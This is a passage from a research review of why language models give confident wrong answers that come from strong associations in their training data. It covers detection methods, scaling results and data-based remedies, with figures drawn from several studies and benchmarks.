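As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about the new people and correctly answered fewer questions about the people they had learned about. This happened in all the models, which ranged from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better. Training a model to refuse questions about one attribute, such as employers, did not carry over to other attributes.

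In one mid-sized model, accuracy fell mainly because the model often said "I don't know" when it could have answered. It hardly ever gave a wrong answer about a person in the training text, even at a ρ of 0.9. The surname made known and unknown people harder to tell apart, but it didn't override the facts the model had learned. This is only limited evidence against the view that such patterns simply override learned facts. At a ρ of 0.9, only about a tenth of the known people break the surname's pattern, so overrides could have affected few answers. The training text also described each person 50 times, which may have fixed the facts more firmly than ordinary text fixes an obscure one.

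### Why a model that generalises is confident about exceptions

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* explains the result with kernel regression, a much simpler learner than a language model. Kernel regression predicts a new case's label from the labels of its training cases, giving more weight to those most like the new case. A setting called the bandwidth determines how similar a training case has to be to count.

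In the mathematical model, each case is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In one region 99% of labels are +1, and in another 99% are −1. These regions represent strong associations, such as the one between surname and birthplace. Elsewhere the labels are random, like arbitrary facts that a learner can only memorise. The average label in the mostly positive region is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

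It is −0.98 in the mostly negative region and 0 in the random one. The size of the prediction, ignoring its sign, serves as the learner's confidence, and a detector flags any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. For the detector to work, the learner must be confident about cases from its training data and unsure about new ones. The researchers analysed three learners, whose confidence with plenty of training data is roughly as follows:

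| Learner | Training cases | New cases, associated regions | New cases, random region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths out irregular labels | 0.98 or 0, depending on region | 0.98 | 0 |
| Uses a very narrow bandwidth | Close to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fits every label and still generalises | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

With a very narrow bandwidth, detecting errors is trivial because the learner outputs zero for anything outside its training data. But such a learner has only memorised its cases. The main theorem concerns a learner that fits every label and still generalises. It must use the association to predict new cases well, so its confidence in the associated regions approaches 0.98, and no threshold below that will flag its errors there. One in a hundred new cases in those regions has the opposite label, and the learner is as confident about that case as about the other 99.

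A confidence of 0.98 is justified, however, when 99% of the answers are right. A weaker association would lower the confidence. If only 75% of the labels in a region were +1, the average would be 0.5, and a threshold of 0.6 would flag every new case there. The theorem shows that confidence doesn't reveal the rare exceptions to a strong association, which does the most harm when people ask mainly about exceptions. Like the surname experiment, the theorem concerns gaps in knowledge, because the learner in the last row of the table gets every exception in its training data right.

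The result extends to neural networks, including transformers, through an approximation that holds for extremely wide networks whose parameters barely change during training. Working language models probably don't fit that description well. The theorem also covers only the size of the prediction, so some other internal signal might still reveal the exceptions.

### Real models and Wikipedia overlap

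The Tsinghua researchers then put SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each question ten times and kept the most common answer. To approximate association strength, they calculated the Jaccard similarity between the names and other entities in the question and those in the answer, counted over all Wikipedia articles, and sorted the questions into five groups by this similarity.

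Average confidence rose with overlap, measured both by the certainty the models stated on a scale from 1 to 5 and by the agreement between the ten runs. On the two open models, where the researchers could use probabilities and internal states, every detector got worse as overlap rose. In the group with the highest overlap, most detectors barely beat chance.

The researchers conclude that stronger associations make models more confident even when they are wrong. The confidence averages cannot establish this, because they include right answers. Suppose that in both the low-overlap and high-overlap groups, right answers have an average stated certainty of 4.5 and wrong ones 3.0. If 20% of answers are right in the low-overlap group and 60% in the high-overlap group, the overall averages are 3.3 and 3.9, even though wrong answers are equally confident in both groups.

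The detection results are better evidence because AUROC compares right and wrong answers within each group and does not depend on how many there are of each. AUROC falls when overlap is high, which means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Average confidence rises at the same time, so the most likely reason is that confidence in wrong answers increases.

Fame could still distort the comparison, though perhaps less than expected. London appears in so many articles that its Jaccard similarity with any one musician is close to zero, whereas two obscure names that appear only in the same article have a similarity of 1. The groups therefore differ in how exclusively the names appear together, as well as in how famous they are. The groups also don't show how many of the errors are association errors, because they are based only on the overlap for the model's answer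 and not for the correct one. A better test would use only wrong answers, compare each with the correct answer, and match the questions by how well known their subjects are.

### Wrong answers that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues did separate wrong answers by type. They asked two open models for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the output probabilities by more than the average for right answers, they called the error *associated*, and otherwise *unassociated*. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. These are the AUROC values for telling each type from right answers:

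| Signal, LLaMA-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Best probe of internal states | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Internal states during unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those during associated errors largely overlapped with those during correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

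Refusal training failed in the same way. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors. The model then declined 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of questions that had led to associated errors.

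Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Blocking a name changes the output most when the model had concentrated its probability on an answer specific to that person, so sorting by the size of the change also sorts by confidence. An error counted as associated only if the change exceeded the average for right answers. Right answers did not have to meet that threshold, so it is unsurprising that answer probability could not distinguish them from associated errors. The sorting also measures how much the output depends on the name, which is not the same as how often the name and the answer co-occur.

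The results show that 16% of LLaMA's errors can't be detected from confidence. These associated errors are more common for well-known people. In the most popular of three groups, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, compared with 1% and 94% in the least popular group. Even for famous people, most errors were of the type that can be detected from confidence.

### Confident errors on facts the model can state

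In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that missing knowledge cannot explain. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then added a preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then answered some of the questions incorrectly. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and how much sampled answers differed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

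Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the confidence threshold, so most were below it, even though the models could state the facts involved. If many of these errors are overrides, then overrides often do come with lower confidence, which is consistent with the theorem of Hu and colleagues.

Mistral-7B-Instruct repeated many of its confident errors under two different preambles, more than chance would explain. On a set of trivia questions, the two sets of errors had a Jaccard similarity of 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. Training to follow instructions made confident errors harder to spot. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

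*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group, found that under such preambles, models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they otherwise answered reliably. Even an instruction to be accurate led Llama-3.1-8B to change its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral-7B to change its answer for the Java Trench's location from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Mistral's error looks like an association error because the Pacific has most of the world's deep trenches, but neither study counted co-occurrences in training data.

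### Signals that remain

Agreement between runs is a particularly poor guide to errors that a model makes with high probability. *The Alignment Paradox* compared right and wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, largely because it varies too little at such high probabilities to be informative. If a whole answer has a probability of 0.95, ten runs will all return it about 60% of the time, whether it is true or false.

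The entropy of the model's final layer did better, scoring 0.686 and 0.732. When the top token has 95% of the probability, the entropy depends on how the other 5% is distributed. It is 0.20 in natural logarithms if one other token gets all of it, and 0.43 if 100 tokens share it equally. A wider spread apparently indicates some remaining uncertainty.

Probes of internal states can also detect some of these errors. Simhi and colleagues trained one specifically on confident errors about known facts, and it outperformed general methods by 1% to 5%. But the signal is weak. At a typical threshold, the best LLaMA probe that Cheang and colleagues tested caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

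Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for fragility behind a confident answer. They reason that training supports a real fact from many directions, so small changes to the model barely affect it, whereas a "stubborn" error depends on a few memorised details. Their method calculates the gradient g, the adjustment to the parameters that would make the model's own answer more likely. It then adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question, calculates a new gradient g′, and combines the two:

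risk score = size of g × (1 − similarity in direction between g and g′)

Liew and colleagues report that this score detects confident errors better than methods based on entropy or internal states. It would probably not detect association errors, because many contexts also support a common association, which by their reasoning should make it as stable as a fact. The size of g also shrinks as the answer's probability approaches 1, so the score partly measures ordinary confidence.

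Researchers can also ask a model to check its own statements. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write false sentences by changing one detail of a true one, such as a musician's country from Scotland to Ireland. When asked whether the sentences contained misinformation, the model caught 21.9% of the false ones, or 58.2% if it first reasoned step by step. It did better on popular subjects. Stating facts about a subject can evidently help a model detect a contradiction. But the model wrote these falsehoods on request, and when the researchers hid the changed detail and asked it to fill in the gap, it chose the same false detail only 3.17% of the time. The test therefore reveals little about errors that a model makes because it assigns them a high probability.

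The most promising method examines what the model's confidence depends on, rather than how high it is. *When the Wrong Key Wins* describes a question about which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no association with an act called the All-Stars. The detail about the All-Stars rules out Clapton, but the model chose him. The method finds the keyword that most affects the model's preference between the two names, removes it and repeats the question. If a misleading association caused the error, the model should move towards the other name. If the original answer was right, removing the keyword that supported it tends to leave the model without a clear preference.

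The method detects errors by how support for the two names changes when a keyword is removed. The size of the shift in the model's preference would not be enough, since it was about the same for right answers (0.50) as for wrong ones (0.45). The method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on Scientist QA questions where the model's outputs had shown that it had learned the deciding facts. Those questions suit the method unusually well because each offers exactly two candidates. For an open question, a developer would first have to find a plausible rival to the model's answer, and if the model had never learned the right answer, removing a keyword could not produce it.

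## Whether the failure shrinks with scale

If larger models simply stopped making association errors, it would matter less that confidence often fails to reveal them. Whether they do stop depends on which of four quantities one measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of factual questions that a model answers correctly.
- **False assertions** are its wrong answers, as a share of all questions. A model can make fewer of them by learning more facts or by declining more often.
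- **The association share** is the fraction of those wrong answers that are association errors.
- **Error at a fixed imbalance** is how often a model gets a fact wrong when a competing fact appears in the training data a set number of times as often, such as 100 to 1.

Scale here means the number of parameters. Newer models also differ from older ones in their data and later training, so progress from year to year does not by itself show an effect of size.

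### Accuracy on facts

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answer questions about an entity more accurately when more training documents mention it, and that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. Li notes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) that this relationship with size explained 98% of the variance within BLOOM, a family of open models.

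*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combined the two effects in one formula. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared the 8,913 references with library databases, and each reference received a quality score from 0 to 1 for correct details and relevance. Smith co-founded the service, but in a human check that excluded Smith's ratings, it never marked an invented reference as real.

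Their explanation starts from the idea that a network stores more facts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent different facts overlap slightly. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up a little of the others as noise. Between random directions, the typical overlap is 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions. It is 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions and 0.005 with 40,000. A larger model therefore has less noise, while a fact that appears more often in training has a stronger signal. The model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the noise:

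log(signal / noise) = b × log(frequency of the fact) + ½ × log(number of dimensions)

Here b measures how quickly repetition strengthens the signal. Because the logarithm turns a ratio into a sum, frequency and size can compensate for each other. Smith and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of publications on the topic. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest where its value is 0.5. The formula explains 60% of the variance in the scores. Within single model families it explains 74% to 94%, although each family had only three to six models.

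The curve is nearly straight around its middle, where a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 0.224 to the score in the Llama family, and a tenfold increase in a topic's literature adds about 0.080 across all families. A model therefore scores about 3 × 0.080 = 0.24 lower on a topic with a thousandth of the literature, and needs roughly ten times the parameters to make up the difference. The full formula gives a similar answer. To score 0.5, a model needs about 44 billion parameters on a topic with a million publications and about 375 billion on a topic with a thousand.

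These figures probably overstate the effect of frequency. A model asked for any ten references on climate change can pick the most famous of 1.2 million publications, but on the rural topic it has only a few dozen to choose from. Narrow topics would be harder even if every paper were equally well known. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a literature reflects both how often its facts are repeated and how many facts it contains. They also had no access to the models' training data.

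Their citation data are better evidence that frequency matters. The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models seem to recall less cited papers in addition to the highly cited ones.

Larger models improve slowly on the rarest facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far beyond the model sizes used to fit the curve.

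Li found the same dependence on size with 1,400 short questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to accuracy. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points for each month later a model was released, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test that requires reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Li argues that developers can find more compact ways to reason, but that storing an arbitrary fact takes a certain number of bits whatever the method. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and earlier studies estimated that models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

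Part of this result follows from how Li selected the questions. Li used six reference models of increasing size to set each question's level, and dropped about 15% of the questions because a larger model got them wrong and a smaller one got them right. Li treats this pattern as a sign that the question is ambiguous, but a misleading association that grows stronger with model size would produce the same pattern. The test may therefore have excluded some of the errors that matter most here.

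Because accuracy rises reliably with size, Li also uses it to estimate the parameter counts of models whose developers do not disclose them. GPT-5.5's accuracy corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For Claude Opus, the estimates fall from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes this drop to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models. Refusing more often can lower a model's accuracy even if it has stored just as many facts.

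### False assertions

Smith and colleagues told the models to list ten references and nothing else, so the models had little opportunity to decline. In that setting, higher accuracy nearly always means fewer false assertions. Most questions do allow "I don't know", and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has a test of factual recall that takes this into account. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy and two other measures:

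net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + unanswered questions)

Any two of the three measures determine how many questions a model got right, got wrong or left without a full answer. These are the results for some leading models of 2026, worked out from the published scores:

| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Hallucination rate |
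|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, version 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% means that when it failed to give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining, not that most of its answers were false.

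The two versions are not directly comparable. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, revised ambiguous ones, and added new ones. Most models' scores fell as a result.

Even so, the best models have improved. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the harder version.

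Much of the recent improvement comes from models declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If the older model answered 60% of the questions correctly, its wrong answers would make up 92% of the remaining 40%, or about 37% of all questions. The newer model's wrong answers would make up about 18%. The gain in accuracy alone would have reduced that share only to 33%.

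In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's newest models still guessed more than half the time when they lacked the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra. If Astra's accuracy was about 68%, it answered roughly 19% of the questions incorrectly.

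A model's size is a poor guide to how often it declines to answer. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis had recorded on version 1 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Even a model that knows very little can achieve such a rate by declining almost every question it can't answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rate of 94%, even though it produced the best references of any model that Smith and colleagues tested.

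arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) contrasts DeepSeek's 94% with the 28% of GLM-5.2, which has less than half as many parameters, and argues that models trained on large amounts of factual text learn always to have an answer. But these models come from different developers with different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Scale alone does not seem to make a model better at declining to answer when it should. Larger models in the surname experiment were no better at refusing, and commercial models of 2026 invented package names about as often as those of 2024. The best recent models make fewer false assertions, but training a model to decline can matter as much as how many facts it has learned.

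### What reasoning and search change

Letting a model reason at length before it answers gives it no new facts, but can help it find stored ones. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without extended thinking. Thinking raised accuracy in 18 pairs, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points. The effect ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benefit was greatest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the most obscure ones, as expected if thinking only retrieves stored facts.

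Reasoning can help more when a model has the deciding fact but doesn't use it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on pairs of similar scientists showed. Zhang and colleagues had less success with older models in their overshadowing tests. When they told Llama-2-7B to reason step by step about the dates of events, its accuracy fell from 41.4% to 40.4%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 39.5% to 37.0%. Generating several answers and choosing the one most consistent with the rest lowered Llama's accuracy on the synthetic statements from 20.8% to 16.4%. If an association produces the same error in most of the answers, this method will tend to select that error. Neither model was trained in long reasoning as recent models are, which may explain why step-by-step prompts didn't help.

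Search changes the task from recalling a fact to finding and reading it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores for three models of late 2025:

| Model | Closed-book questions | Questions with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two sets contain different questions, so comparing the columns does not show how much search improved each model. But the gap between the best and worst of the three models shrinks from 46 points to 11, which suggests that stored knowledge matters much less when a model can look things up.

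Search should help against association errors too, because it puts the deciding fact in the prompt, as when models had both scientists' profiles. However, a model that decides when to search may skip the search if it is confident, and a strong association can make it confident. It may also retrieve the wrong document, which can lead it to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right, as happened in the tests on cloud functions.

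### Errors at a fixed imbalance

One experiment found that a larger model can make more errors. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on random token sequences, keeping the ratio of common to rare facts and the length of the shared wording constant. They measured the relative hallucination rate R, which compares how readily a model gives the common answer where that answer is wrong and where it is right. R rose with the logarithm of model size, just as it did with relative popularity. If larger models recall the common fact at least as well as smaller ones, a rise in R means that the false answer has become more likely.

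Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so absorb the rare fact into the common pattern. They did not test this mechanism directly. Limited capacity cannot be the cause, because the training text contained at most 19.6 million tokens and the largest model had more than 600 parameters per token. Models are normally trained on far more tokens than they have parameters, so the result may not hold in ordinary training.

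Five of the model sizes compared belong to the Pythia family, but most of the larger models have other designs, so size was not the only difference. Random tokens also have no meaning that a larger model could use to tell two facts apart. However, the law's predictions for fine-tuned models were slightly more accurate for size than for popularity and length.

This finding is compatible with the improvement that Smith and colleagues measured, because the two studies concern different kinds of interference. In the signal-to-noise account, the noise comes from many unrelated facts, and extra dimensions reduce their overlap. But two facts with nearly the same wording may overlap in any number of dimensions, unless the model learns to give enough weight to the words that distinguish them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is arithmetically possible for total errors to fall while overrides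 increase.

Suppose one in ten of 1,000 facts has a much more common rival. The smaller model lacks 40% of all facts and the larger one lacks 10%. Each model gives a wrong answer whenever it lacks a fact. When a model has stored a fact that has a rival, the rival overrides the fact 50% of the time in the smaller model and 70% in the larger one.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from missing facts | 400 | 100 |
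| Stored facts with a rival | 60 | 90 |
| Errors from overrides | 30 | 63 |
| All errors | 430 | 163 |
| Overrides as a share of errors | 7% | 39% |

The larger model makes less than half as many errors as the smaller one, but more than twice as many overrides. This is partly because a rival answer is more likely to override a stored fact in the larger model, and partly because that model has more stored facts.

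Developers usually train larger models on more text, which can raise every count without changing the ratios. The overshadowing law predicts no benefit from this, whereas the signal-to-noise account predicts better recall. An experiment could test these predictions by varying model size and the absolute counts separately. So far, the evidence that errors at a fixed imbalance increase with model size comes only from small models and artificial data.

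### The share of errors that associations explain

The association share is the least well measured of the four quantities, but the invented references in the study by Smith and colleagues provide some evidence. The smallest models relied on the most common names and titles. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics, so the surnames look like guesses based on overall frequency. Llama 3.2 1B listed nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Unlike the surnames, the book is at least associated with its subject.

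Larger models more often distorted real papers. The figures for Llama are:

| Llama model | Fully correct | No real paper found | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 13% | 15% |

The in-between group contains real papers cited with some wrong details, as well as cases the service could not settle. It makes up 40% of the smallest model's imperfect references and 54% of the largest model's, so complete inventions declined faster than partial errors. This fits the idea that larger models have fewer gaps and relatively more trouble retrieving what they have stored, but a wrong year or co-author need not come from a strong association.

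Cheang and colleagues' study of errors in LLaMA-3-8B suggests a similar shift. Errors that depended strongly on the person's name made up a much larger share of wrong answers about famous people than about obscure ones. If larger models learn about obscure people as thoroughly as smaller models learn about famous ones, these errors should make up a larger share of wrong answers as models grow, though they are not necessarily association errors.

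Li's results suggest that errors about the most obscure facts come from guessing. When two models from different developers both answered a question about such a fact wrongly, they almost never gave the same answer. The median rate of agreement was zero and the mean was 2%, compared with 30% to 55% for closely related models that probably share the same parameters. Many developers train on much of the same web text, so strong associations in that text should often lead different models to the same error, as seems to have happened with some invented package names.

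But Li chose questions whose answers were hard to predict from anything else. Many are about founding years, where no wrong answer is especially prominent, so the low agreement is weak evidence about facts that do have a prominent wrong answer. Even high agreement would not prove that an association caused the error, since one developer may have trained a model on another model's output. Li suspects this of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which shared 36% to 50% of its wrong answers with several other companies' models.

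There is still no measurement of how the share of errors attributable to association changes with size within one model family whose training text researchers can search. Pythia would be suitable because its models come in many sizes and were trained on the Pile, the corpus in which Kang and Choi counted co-occurrences. Researchers could ask every model the same questions and record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. For each wrong answer, they would count how often it and the right answer each appear with the subject in the Pile.

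Researchers would also need a separate baseline for each model size, using equally common wrong candidates. Larger models learn the better-known facts first, so their remaining errors are about rarer facts. As in Kang and Choi's analysis, that alone would raise the raw association share, even if the models chose their wrong answers at random. Researchers could also repeat the analysis on the questions that every size gets wrong. Pythia's largest model has only 12 billion parameters, so developers of frontier models would have to run the same analysis on their own training data to show whether the trend continues.

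## What follows for the choice of training data

A larger model may still make errors that come from an imbalance in its training data, so the natural next step is to change the data. The two main explanations recommend different changes. Suppose the training text states a rare fact 10 times and a competing fact with similar wording 1,000 times:

| Change to the text | Rare fact | Competing fact | Ratio |
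|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 100:1 |
| Twice as much text from the same source | 20 | 2,000 | 100:1 |
| Nine-tenths of the competing statements removed | 10 | 100 | 10:1 |
| Ninety statements of the rare fact added | 100 | 1,000 | 10:1 |

On the override view, only the ratio of mentions of the competing fact to mentions of the rare fact matters, so removing some mentions of the competing fact should help and doubling all the text should not. If the model never learned the rare fact, doubling the text should help, while removing mentions of the competing fact should help only if it frees memory.

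Both explanations are reasons to add statements of the rare fact itself to the training data. This is hard on a large scale, because developers would have to know which facts are rare and find or write true text about them.

### More text from the same source

Adding more text of the same kind reduces the number of missing facts slowly. The singleton rate estimates how much the corpus lacks. If the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to 1/k², this rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of text, so halving it takes four times as much text. If frequencies decline less steeply, halving it takes even more.

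Longer training does not close the gap in recall between frequent and rare facts either. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared snapshots of a model at different stages of training. The model was more likely to recall frequent facts than rare ones, and this tendency appeared early and grew stronger over time. This does not imply that rare facts became harder to recall.

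Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) argue in *Let there be a clock on the beach* that more data from "the same biased world" cannot stop image-captioning models from mentioning objects that aren't in the image, because objects would still appear together at the same rate or a higher one. They are right about the rates, but a larger collection also contains more kitchens without sinks, so a model that mentions absent sinks because it recognises empty worktops poorly could still improve.

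Developers can also repeat some of their training text. When Miao and Kearns fine-tuned transformers on short biographies, repeating a small sample of the training examples significantly reduced false statements in six of eight configurations, without lowering accuracy. This gives developers a reason to question the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data. However, repetition worsens calibration, because the model becomes overconfident about the repeated examples.

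The override view gives a reason for caution about repeating statements in training data. Repeating a statement once doubles its count relative to every competing fact, which should make it more likely to overshadow them. The overall rate of false statements could fall even if some facts were overshadowed.

### Removing facts that fit the statistics

Kang and Choi tested the effect of removing facts from the data used to fine-tune GPT-J. They scored each fact by the share of Pile documents mentioning its subject that also contain the right answer. Within each relation, such as birthplace, they dropped the 10%, 30% or 50% of facts with the highest scores, so the model saw fewer cases in which the right answer very often appears with the subject. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy after dropping the same number of facts at random.

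With half the facts removed, the filtered model did better than the comparison model on rare facts and worse on frequent ones. On facts that neither model had seen in fine-tuning, the two performed about equally, regardless of how often the subject and answer appeared together.

The filtered model probably did better on rare facts because it had trained on about twice as many of the ones in the test as the model trained after random removal. Kang and Choi tested both on the original training set, which included the facts they had dropped. If a relation has 50 frequent and 50 rare facts, their filter keeps all 50 rare ones, while random removal keeps about 25.

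Comparing the three filtering levels mostly avoids this problem, because the rarest facts remain in the training set at every level. As Kang and Choi removed more of the frequent facts, accuracy on those facts fell considerably, but accuracy on rare facts barely improved.

The experiment also left the Pile unchanged, so GPT-J had learned its associations before the filtering began. The experiment therefore tested whether a short round of fine-tuning could undo those associations, and the fine-tuning seems not to have done so.

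### What flattening the statistics costs

Remedies that weaken co-occurrence associations could reduce accuracy on frequent facts, because the term that most often appears with a subject is often the right answer. Always choosing that term answered about 60% of Kang and Choi's questions correctly when the candidates were limited to a list. Such a remedy therefore has to prevent more errors than it causes.

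Suppose a model has stored the birthplaces of 800 out of 1,000 British musicians. Among both these 800 and the other 200, 30% were born in London and 1% in each of 70 other towns. The model guesses "London" for the 200 and is right about 60 of them. Of the 800, 560 were born outside London, and the association with London overrides the stored birthplace for one in ten of these, which causes 56 errors.

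If developers evened out the training text so that no town stood out, the 56 overrides might disappear. But random guesses among 71 places would be right for only about 3 of the 200 missing birthplaces, so the model would lose about 57 right answers and gain 56.

These numbers are invented, but they show what the outcome depends on. Flattening helps most when a model has stored nearly all the relevant facts and overrides are common. It does harm when most of the facts are missing, unless the model can decline to answer. Guesses spread over 71 places would also be easier to detect than a confident "London", which would help refusal training.

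### Evening out the objects in captions

Biten and colleagues changed which objects appeared together in COCO's captions. They gave a captioning model the names of the objects in each picture as an extra input. During training, they replaced an object in both the caption and the list of names, so that "a person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog", but left the image data unchanged. The model trained on either the original caption or the altered one, chosen at random with equal probability. They also removed adjectives, since "small" and "black" may describe a cat but not the object that replaces it.

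They tried three ways of choosing the replacement:

- **Uniform:** each of the 80 kinds of object is equally likely.
- **Inverse:** an object is more likely to be the replacement if it rarely appears with the other object in the caption.
- **Updating:** this follows the inverse rule but adjusts the counts after every swap, so that the new pairs do not become too common in turn.

The share of captions with an invented object (the CHAIR-s measure) changed as follows for two captioning models, UpDown and AoA:

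| Version | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With object names | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With names and uniform swaps | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| With names and inverse swaps | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| With names and updating swaps | 5.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the object names, which give the model better information about the picture. For UpDown, they account for 3.7 of the 4.2 percentage points. The swaps helped more when the names were always correct than when they came from an object detector. With correct names, the best swaps lowered AoA's rate from 4.4% to 2.7%. Updating swaps slightly reduced UpDown's score for agreement with human captions, from 112.7 to 110.7, and the other two kinds of swap hardly changed it.

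Even the effect of the swaps may not come from flatter co-occurrence statistics. After a swap, the image data still show a person, but the caption and the list of object names mention a fork, so the model can predict "fork" only from the list. The swaps evidently taught the model to rely more on the names. When Biten and colleagues blanked out the image data, 35.8% of UpDown's captions contained an invented object after training without swaps, compared with 20.2% after training with updating swaps.

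More recently, Yang and colleagues edited the pictures instead, using their photographs with covered objects to create training data. The model wrote pairs of sentences that continued the same description, one mentioning only objects that a detector could find and the other including an absent object. Further training then made the accurate sentence more likely relative to the false one.

On separate test pictures, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned the hidden object fell from 68.6% to 18.8%. When asked directly whether the object was visible, the model wrongly answered "yes" 28.1% of the time, down from 52.2%. An earlier method, SENTINEL, uses similar pairs of sentences without the misleading pictures and left both rates at about 38%, so including the pictures seems to help.

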